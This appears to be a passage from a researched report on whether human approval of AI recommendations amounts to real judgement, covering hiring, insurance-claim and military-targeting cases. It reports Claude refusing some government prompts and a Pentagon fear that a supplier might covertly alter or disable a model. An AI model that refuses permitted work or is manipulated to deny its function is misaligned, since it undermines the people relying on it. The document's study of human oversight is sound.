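California is more specific about what the person must do. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a person counts as involved only if they

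- know how to interpret and use the output,
- review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The definition does not mention time, though a reviewer with twenty seconds could hardly do the analysis. If the reviewer does not meet the definition, a business making a significant decision, such as whether to hire someone, must generally let people opt out of the technology or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. It must also explain in plain language what the original reviewer does in the process. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the agency's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

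California's earlier *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* used a broader definition, based on the technology's influence on decisions. It also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decision-making, for instance where a person treats its output as a key factor. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), substantial revisions in spring 2025 left a relatively narrow definition. New York City's rule on hiring tools is closer to the old draft. As the law firm Paul Hastings quotes it, the rule covers scores and recommendations used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". If a well-trained recruiter reads every application but gives great weight to a score, the software probably falls within New York City's wording but outside California's.

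### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's hiring software. He says every application failed. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday responded that federal anti-discrimination laws did not cover it because it was a software supplier.

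Those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a supplier can be such an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had done so. On the plaintiff's account, the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". It made no difference to Lin that software, rather than a person, carried out the delegated function.

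Lin contrasted Workday with the supplier of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty. The supplier is not an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in determining whom to hire. Nor is an email provider whose service delivers the rejections. A simple causal test would not distinguish Workday from the spreadsheet supplier, since some applicants might have been hired if the spreadsheet had not filtered them out. The difference seems to be who supplied the criterion. The employer chose the age limit, whereas Workday's tools allegedly produced their own assessments of who was suitable.

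Part of the evidence was a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. The timing suggests that software rejected the application, but it doesn't show whose criterion the software applied. An employer's own rule, such as a required licence, could produce a rejection just as quickly, and that would be closer to the spreadsheet case. At this stage Mobley needed only a plausible account, and Lin had to accept the alleged facts as true.

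Lin was also concerned about a gap in liability. At the hearing, the court described a supplier that sells employers a tool it knows will screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, but doesn't tell them. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could not be sued for intentional discrimination unless they knew. Without agency liability, it appeared that nobody would be liable for it. The CJEU had faced a similar gap and treated the score itself as a decision. Lin's solution was to make the supplier liable alongside the employer, so a court following this reasoning need not choose a single decider.

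In the 2024 ruling, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. Lin also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. Those claims concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, regardless of intent.

In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed a nationwide collective action on age discrimination. Workday had objected that its tools' effects could vary between employers, but the court accepted that Mobley had alleged a unified policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (Proskauer, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for this step a low bar.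 Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, in *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026).

The court ruled on a further motion to dismiss in June 2026. The law firm Duane Morris stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits. The employers' association ASE reports that key disability and California-law claims can proceed, including one that treats employment gaps as a proxy for disability. It also says that a California-based supplier may now be liable under state law for discriminatory outcomes nationwide, though it considers this reading a stretch and thinks an appeal court could overturn it. Seyfarth, which represents employers, complains in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the court's 2025 ruling gave more weight to Mobley's claims about the products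 than to Workday's evidence. That is unsurprising given the low bar the claims had to meet, but because of that low bar, these rulings do not establish how the tools treated any particular application.

### The claims example under each test

In the claims example, a reviewer rules on 500 proposed refusals a month and software pays the other 9,500 claims. Some of the laws above would not apply to the insurer directly. California's rules exclude information that people submit with an insurance claim, because the state's Insurance Code covers it. The AI Act's entry on insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so a system that only scores claims may fall outside the Act's list. The three kinds of test can still apply by analogy.

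| What happened to the claim | Formal test | Causal test | Qualitative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused after the reviewer spent half an hour on the whole file | The reviewer decided | The model and the reviewer both made a difference | The reviewer decided |
| Refused after the reviewer spent twenty seconds on a summary | The reviewer decided | The model and the reviewer both made a difference, and the summary may have too | No person decided |
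| Refused automatically after 48 hours because nobody opened the file | Nobody signed, though the insurer chose the default | The model made a difference, and so did the reviewer's silence | No person decided |
| Paid automatically because of a low score | Nobody signed, though a manager set the threshold | The score made a difference only if a reviewer would have refused the claim | No person decided |

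The formal and qualitative tests give different results for the refusal that took twenty seconds. They also require different amounts of staff time. 500 reviews a month take under three hours at twenty seconds each and 250 hours at half an hour each. An insurer that only needs signatures can save about 247 hours a month and still tell every claimant that a person decided.

A defender of the formal test could reply that a signature is meant to identify someone who must answer for the refusal, not to measure thought. The claimant then knows whom to challenge, the reviewer can't blame the software, and nobody has to investigate what the reviewer was thinking. These are good reasons to require a signature, but they don't make it evidence of judgement. Holding the reviewer responsible may also be unfair if a manager set a quota that allowed only twenty seconds per file.

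The causal test has a different problem, which is that it identifies contributors without choosing between them. The insurer pays every claim that the model doesn't flag, so each refusal depends on a high score, however careful the reviewer is. Each refusal also depends on the reviewer, who could have overturned it. The "determining role" standard in the SCHUFA ruling requires more than making a difference, but the CJEU gave no threshold beyond accepting that "almost all cases" was enough. Defenders of the test can answer that causation in such systems is in fact shared, and that *Mobley* shows how a court can hold more than one party responsible.

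The qualitative test is the best of the three at separating a real review from a token one, but it applies only where there is a reviewer. Even an excellent reviewer of the 500 flagged claims has no influence on the other 9,500, which are paid automatically. Those payments presumably count as significant decisions under the UK Act, whose general rule covers any legal effect on a person, good or bad. (The parallel rule for law enforcement covers only adverse effects.) It is also hard to prove afterwards what a reviewer understood. Defenders can reply that an insurer can arrange much of what the test requires in advance, by training reviewers, giving them the whole file and the power to overturn, and limiting their caseload. Evidence would still be needed to show whether reviewers use that power.

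### A reviewer who always agrees

Even a 100% approval rate does not by itself show that the model decides and the reviewer adds nothing. Suppose that in one month all 500 proposed refusals are correct and the reviewer approves every one. The score then leads to refusal in 100% of flagged cases, more than the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA ruling. But a reviewer who studied every file and judged each one correctly would also have approved all 500.

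A causal test should be able to distinguish these possibilities, but whether it does depends on what "without the output" means. One version removes the recommendation from the screen and leaves the reviewer with the file. The other reverses it, so the screen proposes paying a claim the insurer ought to refuse. The table applies both versions to three reviewers who all approved the same correct refusal.

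| Reviewer | If the recommendation is removed | If the recommendation is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Studies the file and judges it independently | Refuses | Refuses |
| Approves recommendations unread, but would study the file if there were none | Refuses | Pays |
| Cannot assess claims and follows whatever the screen proposes | Unclear | Pays |

Removing the recommendation leaves the outcome the same for both of the first two reviewers, so this test would indicate that the model made no difference, even for a reviewer who never opened the file. Reversing the recommendation distinguishes them. It also seems closer to what people want to know, which is whether a reviewer follows the evidence or the recommendation when the two conflict.

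The first two reviewers also have the same knowledge, power and time, so both would pass a qualitative test that considers only their opportunity to depart from the recommendation. California's wording would exclude the second, who did not review or analyse anything, but proving this would take evidence beyond the approvals themselves.

A defender of the SCHUFA approach might accept that it is unfair to the conscientious reviewer but argue that this matters little, because claimants can't see which kind of reviewer they had and a right to an explanation burdens the insurer relatively little when the refusals are correct. This argument is fairly convincing where the consequence is a duty to explain, but less so where the law prohibits the decision outright, since the insurer might then lose the use of an accurate model because its reviewers rightly agree with it.

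If the model's recommendations are all correct for a month, even a perfect reviewer will reverse none of them. How much the reviewer's agreement reveals therefore depends on how often the model makes mistakes. If a fraction *e* of its proposed refusals are wrong, independently of one another, the probability that a perfect reviewer would overturn none of *n* refusals is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With 500 refusals and an error rate of 2%, this is about 1 in 24,000, so an unbroken run of approvals would be strong evidence that the reviewer misses errors. With an error rate of 0.2%, it is about 37%, and the same run would be unremarkable. The insurer therefore has to estimate the model's error rate from something other than the reviewer's approvals, such as a second reading of a random sample of files.

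## What the software settles before a person looks

In most systems with embedded models, a person gives approval only after the software has filtered the cases, put the rest in order, attached a default to each and often written the summary that the reviewer reads. If the model never flagged a claim, the reviewer won't find it by rereading the files. Before the software handles any case, people have chosen thresholds, prompts and training labels that apply to all of them. Any of these steps can settle an outcome, or come close to it, but none of them appears in a list of who approved what.

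### Filtering and thresholds

Filtering removes cases, or facts about a case, before anyone looks, as Workday's hiring tools allegedly did with Derek Mobley's applications.

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, describes military systems that filter facts as well as cases. Such a system keeps the features it has learned to treat as relevant and gives the operator a profile of a recommended target. Whether an attack is lawful may depend on facts the profile leaves out. For example, a civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a profile may not show what the person was doing at the time. Villar concludes that authorising a ready-made profile is not a meaningful legal judgement, but accepts that operators could still judge well with software that only displays information.

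This seems right for an operator who sees only the profile, but it is too strong for one who can open the original video, ask for another hour of surveillance and say no. Villar gives no evidence on how often operators do that. It is also hard to separate displaying information from selecting it, because no screen can show everything Maven's data sources supply and some rule has to leave most of it out.

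The insurer's filter is easier to measure. Suppose the insurer ought to refuse 400 of the month's 10,000 claims and pay the other 9,600. At one threshold, the model flags 90% of the bad claims and 2% of the valid ones. At a lower threshold, it flags 95% and 5%. The reviewers have 40 hours in total.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims flagged | 360 | 380 |
| Valid claims flagged | 192 | 480 |
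| Total sent to reviewers | 552 | 860 |
| Share of proposed refusals that are wrong | 35% | 56% |
| Bad claims paid unseen | 40 | 20 |
| Reviewer time per claim | 4.3 minutes | 2.8 minutes |

With the lower threshold, reviewers could stop 20 more bad payments, but the software would also propose refusing 288 more valid claims. More of its proposed refusals would be wrong than right, and reviewers' time for each file would fall by about a third, from 4.3 minutes to 2.8. The insurer would need about 62 reviewer hours to keep to 4.3 minutes. Suppose it doesn't add the hours, and reviewers approve 5% of the mistaken refusals when they have 4.3 minutes but 10% when they have 2.8. Wrongful refusals would then rise from about 10 a month to 48, nearly two for each extra bad claim flagged. These error rates are invented, and real reviewers might do better.

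Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which claims get a human decision and how long that decision can take. This person may not know how many bad claims the model misses. When reviewers overturn proposed refusals, the insurer gets some idea of how many valid claims the model flags, but reviewers don't see the unflagged claims. To estimate how many of those are bad, someone would have to read a large sample of them. With 40 bad claims among 9,448, a random sample of 100 would contain no bad claims about two times in three.

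### Ranking and defaults

Ranking matters most when people don't have time to review every case. Suppose the manager picks the lower threshold, which flags 860 claims, but the reviewers insist on spending 4.3 minutes on each. They will finish 552. If the queue puts the highest scores first, these are the same claims the higher threshold would have flagged, and the 308 left unread are 20 bad claims and 288 valid ones.

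The software's default determines what happens to those 308 claims. If it pays any claim that nobody has reviewed within 48 hours, the insurer pays 40 bad claims unseen, the same number as with the higher threshold, so lowering the threshold has achieved nothing. If it refuses them instead, it stops 20 bad payments but sends 288 people with valid claims a refusal that nobody has considered. The order of review also matters. If the oldest claims were read first, the unread 308 would be a rough cross-section of the queue and include about 136 bad claims, so paying by default would cost the insurer far more.

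Maven's ranking of weapons has a similar effect on an officer who has time to consider only the top option. Targeting lists can have defaults too. Suppose staff approve a building as a target in January, a family moves in during March, and nobody checks again. The building is still on the list if approvals last until somebody cancels them, but not if they expire after 30 days. Outdated intelligence reportedly led US forces to target the school in Minab. An expiry date is one guard against that kind of mistake, though it takes up time that staff might need for new targets.

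### Summaries, prompts and training labels

A reviewer with 4.3 minutes for a long file will rely mostly on the summary. Suppose each of the 192 valid claims flagged at the higher threshold has one document that proves it valid, and the summarising model omits that document one time in ten. About 19 of the proposed refusals will then look sound even to a conscientious reviewer who reads only the summary. Omissions are harder to catch than mistakes such as a wrong date, which may clash with something else on the screen. Links from each sentence to its source page help a reviewer check what the summary includes, but they don't show which documents it left out.

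The problem could be worse in military systems. A language model might condense forty reports on a warehouse, of which thirty-nine describe lorries arriving at night and one, from an aid worker, mentions families sheltering inside. The summary "Vehicle activity consistent with a supply depot" would accurately describe nearly all the reports but omit the one that matters most to whether an attack would be lawful.

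The omission may come from the prompt, the instruction that the software sends to the model with every file. "Summarise the grounds for refusal" and "summarise the evidence for and against refusal" would produce different summaries of the same documents, and the choice affects all 552 reviews. A developer who has never handled a claim might have written the prompt quickly. An intelligence unit faces the same kind of choice when it decides whether to ask a model for signs of military use or signs of any use.

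Training labels, the answers attached to the examples a model learns from, are set even earlier. If the insurer trains its model on old claims labelled "paid" or "refused", the model learns to predict what past reviewers did, including any habit of unfairly refusing a certain kind of claimant. In military systems, the people who label images decide what counts as, for example, an armed vehicle. An officer can't look up the model's rule, because nobody wrote one. The labelled images are the closest thing to a rule, and the officer will probably never see them.

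The manager who sets the threshold can more plausibly be called a decision-maker than a labeller can, because the insurer can name the manager, who has the right to choose and could have chosen otherwise. A labeller can hardly be said to have decided any particular claim or strike.

### What a supplier can change

Few insurers or armies train their own language models. A supplier can affect their outcomes through updates, refusals and usage terms, though some of these have a much stronger effect than others.

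Updating the scoring model can have the same effect as changing the threshold. If the new version gives every claim a slightly higher score, the queue might grow from 552 claims to 860, although nobody at the insurer changed the settings. The insurer can protect itself by keeping the old version until it has tested the new one, and by logging which version scored each claim.

A refusal stops a particular piece of work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, in 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, and the court saw no sign that the agency thought the limits malicious or negligent. What happens after a refusal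 depends on the orchestration layer, which might alert someone, try another model or carry on without the output. If the insurer's summarising model refused files that describe a suicide attempt, and the software skipped files without a summary, those claims would sit in the queue until the default applied.

Usage terms are the customer's promises about how it will use the model. They change an outcome only if the customer keeps them or the supplier can enforce them.

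*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) adds some less direct kinds of influence, none of which requires bad intent. A supplier that could withdraw its model has bargaining power even if it never does so. The supplier's own documentation may be the only evidence of why a model suppressed or refused something. Staff may also come to expect only what the dominant model does well.

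### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. The terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to agree, and it refused on the 26th. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from sensitive defence systems.

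Part of the Pentagon's case was about who should decide. Hegseth argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should determine what the armed forces do, and Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto". Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. The other part was about reliability. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, and Michael feared the company might disable or alter the model when the military needed it.

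Anthropic replied that it had based its restrictions on what it knew about how its models fail. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, denied ever objecting to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also said it had no technical way to interfere. Once a model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers must test any new version, which then has to replace the old one entirely.

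In Baum and Laux's terms, the phone call Michael described would formally have made Anthropic a gate for those exceptions, but the software would have run with or without the company's consent. A contract term like that may still influence an officer who doesn't want to breach it. The worry about new versions seems stronger. A supplier's choices in training affect every later use, and tests on sample prompts can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But this is true of every supplier, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on a lack of trust in the company.

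On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also found that the law behind this designation concerns adversaries who might covertly sabotage a system, not suppliers who openly insist on contract terms. The court noted that the Pentagon's reasons had changed within a week in March, from interference during an operation to the risk in model updates.

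In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on a separate designation made under a broader 2018 law. The two judges in the majority had suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The third judge on the panel was not in the majority. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the central finding, that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considers authorised and necessary.

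Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", in a list of words that includes "sabotage", implies deception and does not cover a supplier that enforces its restrictions openly. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law, so both decisions stand and the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

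On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists the case as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

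### Decision sovereignty

Writing in March 2026, soon after the dispute became public, Wei and Shu consider the supplier's influence more a problem of design than of contracts. They argue that a state should have "decision sovereignty", by which they mean control over six elements of any decision that AI supports. The last column of the table applies each element to the insurer.

| Element | What the state would control | Equivalent for the insurer |
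|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | Whether a low score alone is enough for payment |
| Routing | Which model or person gets a task, and what happens if one fails | Where a file goes if the summarising model refuses it |
| Version | When to replace, keep or restore a model | When a new scoring model goes live |
| Constraint | Refusals, escalation thresholds and permitted uses | The threshold for flagging a claim |
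| Audit | Logs, and records of where outputs came from | A record of what lay behind each refusal |
| Action | Final approval | The reviewer's power to approve or overturn |

A person can have the last of these without the other five. Wei and Shu point out that an operator may be formally in the loop while an outside supplier in effect sets the options, the model's behaviour and the limits on its use.

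In Wei and Shu's design, incoming data carries a label showing its source. Commercial models turn the data into summaries, warnings or lists of options in a common format, but never into commands. A state-controlled orchestration layer chooses between models, applies confidence limits and passes difficult cases to more senior people. Reviewers then examine the output, and only authorised people can act on it. The software logs the whole sequence so that staff can investigate it or return to an earlier version. Wei and Shu also propose that buyers test whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

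They describe the paper as conceptual and report no trials. It is also hard to assess from outside because they present the design as a public version of a framework called the Energetic Paradigm and keep the internal methods secret. Shu is affiliated with an institute named after that framework.

The Pentagon's experience suggests that replaceability is worth testing. In early March officials allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude, so they evidently didn't expect to replace it immediately. Huamani's report implies that the removal was still going on in late September, though the litigation may explain some of the delay.

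A common format would not make models interchangeable. If the insurer replaced its scoring model and kept the same numerical threshold, the number of flagged claims could easily rise from 552 to 860, so each replacement needs fresh testing and probably a new threshold. An orchestration layer also cannot remove a refusal that the supplier has trained into a model; it can only send the task elsewhere. Someone also has to build the layer, so a military that made Claude replaceable in the Maven Smart System might still depend on Palantir for the routing, the screens and the logs.

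The design also barely addresses filtering. It places the boundary between analysis and action after human review, but the reviewers see only what the models and routing rules have let through. The state would own more of the filter, which would help with concerns about a supplier's influence but do much less for an officer who needs to know what the filter removed. Readers who think suppliers' restrictions protect the public from governments may see the transfer of control as a loss.

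### Human staffs filter too

Commanders and managers have always relied on other people to filter what they see. Staff officers choose which reports reach a general, and a colonel who presents three options has already discarded others. Senior clerks tell junior ones which files to send to their superiors. The person at the top is responsible for the decision and for how they organised the staff, and this remains true when software does the sorting.

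Comparing the model with people who read every file would also be unfair, because reading 10,000 claims at 4.3 minutes each would take about 725 hours. Reviewers with 40 hours who picked files at random would see about 22 of the 400 bad claims, whereas the model shows them 360.

A manager who lowers a threshold adds 308 people to the queue at once, with no clerk there to object. If the manager instead told twenty clerks to be stricter, each would interpret the instruction differently, and some might argue against it.

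A model's errors are also more uniform than those of a group of clerks. Suppose a clerk misses 40 of the 400 bad claims, and a second clerk, equally good and working independently, reads everything the first one passed. The second clerk should find 36 of the 40. A second copy of the same model, with the same threshold, finds none of the claims the first copy missed. Real clerks share training and habits, so they would do worse, but they would rarely make identical mistakes. A claimant who discovers which wording produces a low score can also use it every time. But the insurer can correct a uniform error with a single change, while twenty clerks may each need retraining.

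A general can ask an intelligence officer why a village isn't on the map, and the officer may mention a doubt that never reached the written report. A language model will also answer such a question, but its answer may not match what produced the original output. A score may result from many small weights rather than a reason that a claimant could dispute. People misstate their reasons too, sometimes without knowing it, but software can be tested in a way that people can't. The insurer can run a claim through the model again with only the claimant's age changed and see whether the score changes, whereas a clerk asked to reassess the claim would remember the first answer.

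## When a human approval is a judgement

An approval is a person's recorded consent to an action that software has proposed. In the claims example, one reviewer might study a file for half an hour before approving the refusal, while another approves it after two seconds. Only the first reviewer has judged the claim, since the second has just consented to the outcome that the model and the manager's threshold had already determined.

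An approval adds judgement only if the reviewer has knowledge, time, the power to refuse, and some evidence that doesn't come from the model. The first three are also the conditions of the qualitative legal test. The reviewer must know about the model's usual mistakes as well as the claim, and must be able to refuse without suffering for it. Without the separate evidence, the reviewer has nothing to check the model's output against.

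*Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the defence analyst Khyati Singh, proposes three similar tests for officers who approve targets. The officer must be able to explain why the system recommends a target, have time for a real legal assessment, and remain free to dismiss a recommendation that the software rates as near certain. The explanation should include the system's weaknesses, such as being unable to tell a fighter with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. Singh has no separate test for independent evidence. An officer who knew about this weakness but had no video to look at would have no way to check whether the system's label was right.

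*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much these conditions matter. In its experiment, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each worker marked one value as right or wrong in each of ten tables. The values were presented as AI output, but the researchers had chosen them. Knowledge seems to have mattered a great deal. The workers caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

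Half the workers also had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through than the other workers did, but they also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no lower. Filling in an extra box is very little work. An insurer adds more when it requires three paragraphs of reasons to overturn a refusal but only one click to approve it.

The results on time are less clear. Total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, but slower workers did better once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no consistent difference. This fits the idea that reviewers need enough time, but that extra time helps little if they don't understand the rules.

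### What an approval adds to accuracy

Let *R* be the software's recommendation, *H* the human's choice and *Y* the right answer. The human's choice adds no information if

P(*Y* | *R*, *H*) = P(*Y* | *R*).

In words, once someone knows the recommendation *R*, learning the reviewer's choice *H* does not change the probability that any particular answer is right. Statisticians call this conditional independence. When it holds, no way of combining *R* and *H* can be right more often than the best rule that uses *R* alone. Reviewers who approve everything meet this definition, as do reviewers who decide by tossing a coin.

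Such an approval can still carry legal responsibility, as it does under the formal test.

The table applies the definition to the 552 claims that the insurer's model flagged at the higher threshold. The software proposes refusing all of them, but 192 are valid.

| Reviewer | Valid claims rescued | Bad claims paid | Claims settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every refusal | 0 | 0 | 65% |
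| Overturns 20% at random | 38 | 72 | 59% |
| Overturns 50% of valid claims and 30% of bad ones | 96 | 108 | 63% |
| Overturns 90% of valid claims and 10% of bad ones | 173 | 36 | 90% |

The first two reviewers add no information. The third does, because 47% of the claims this reviewer overturns are valid, compared with 28% of those left refused. The insurer would still settle slightly more claims correctly by ignoring this reviewer and refusing everything. A reviewer therefore needs information about the right answer to improve accuracy, but having it does not guarantee an improvement.

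More generally, suppose a fraction *e* of the recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer overturns a share *a* of the wrong ones and a share *b* of the right ones. The review improves accuracy only if *ae* > *b*(1 − *e*). In the claims example, *a* has to be nearly twice *b*. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time, *a* would have to be more than 49 times *b*. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would then lower accuracy by overturning more than about 2% of the correct recommendations.

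This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment, the reviewer in the third row is worth having. The definition also assumes a right answer to compare with, which people may dispute when deciding whom to hire or how much civilian harm a target justifies. It describes a series of cases, so it cannot establish whether a reviewer judged a particular file.

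The formal version also explains why the reviewer needs other evidence. Let *E* be everything the reviewer sees or knows about the case beyond the recommendation, and let I(*Y*; *H* | *R*) measure how much the reviewer's choice reveals about the right answer once *R* is known. If the reviewer has no other source of information about *Y*, then

I(*Y*; *H* | *R*) ≤ I(*Y*; *E* | *R*).

A reviewer can contribute only information that the recommendation doesn't already reflect. If the screen shows only the recommendation and the reviewer knows nothing else about the claim, the reviewer contributes nothing, however conscientious they are. The new information can come from the same file that the model read, if the reviewer notices something in it that the recommendation doesn't reflect.

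### When reviewers follow wrong advice

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to follow incorrect advice or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Most experiments test only the first kind of error, by planting wrong recommendations.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the three sound recommendations had the same effect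 in both groups, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not establish whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Experienced reviewers also accept wrong suggestions from AI, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. People may come to trust real systems in much the same way.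 *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of a more accurate model's mistakes, though it makes fewer of them.

People who know that a model is defective do not necessarily correct for it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone. Others had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality or from one that favoured men and Germans, and were told which kind they had. The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. In later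 interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, which suggests that the freedom to refuse a recommendation depends on more than whether the software allows it.

Reviewers can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could use a language model scored a median of 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Distrust is one explanation, but the doctors may also have asked the model worse questions than the researchers did.

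### An aircraft-identification experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from partly hidden features. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described that source as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

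Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these rates include every changed answer, whether or not the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is nearly guessing may have good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested.

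Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the public hardly distinguished between them.

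West Point's training may explain this, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who can identify the aircraft themselves need less advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores. The cadets were volunteers answering a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, so their results may not apply to officers in combat.

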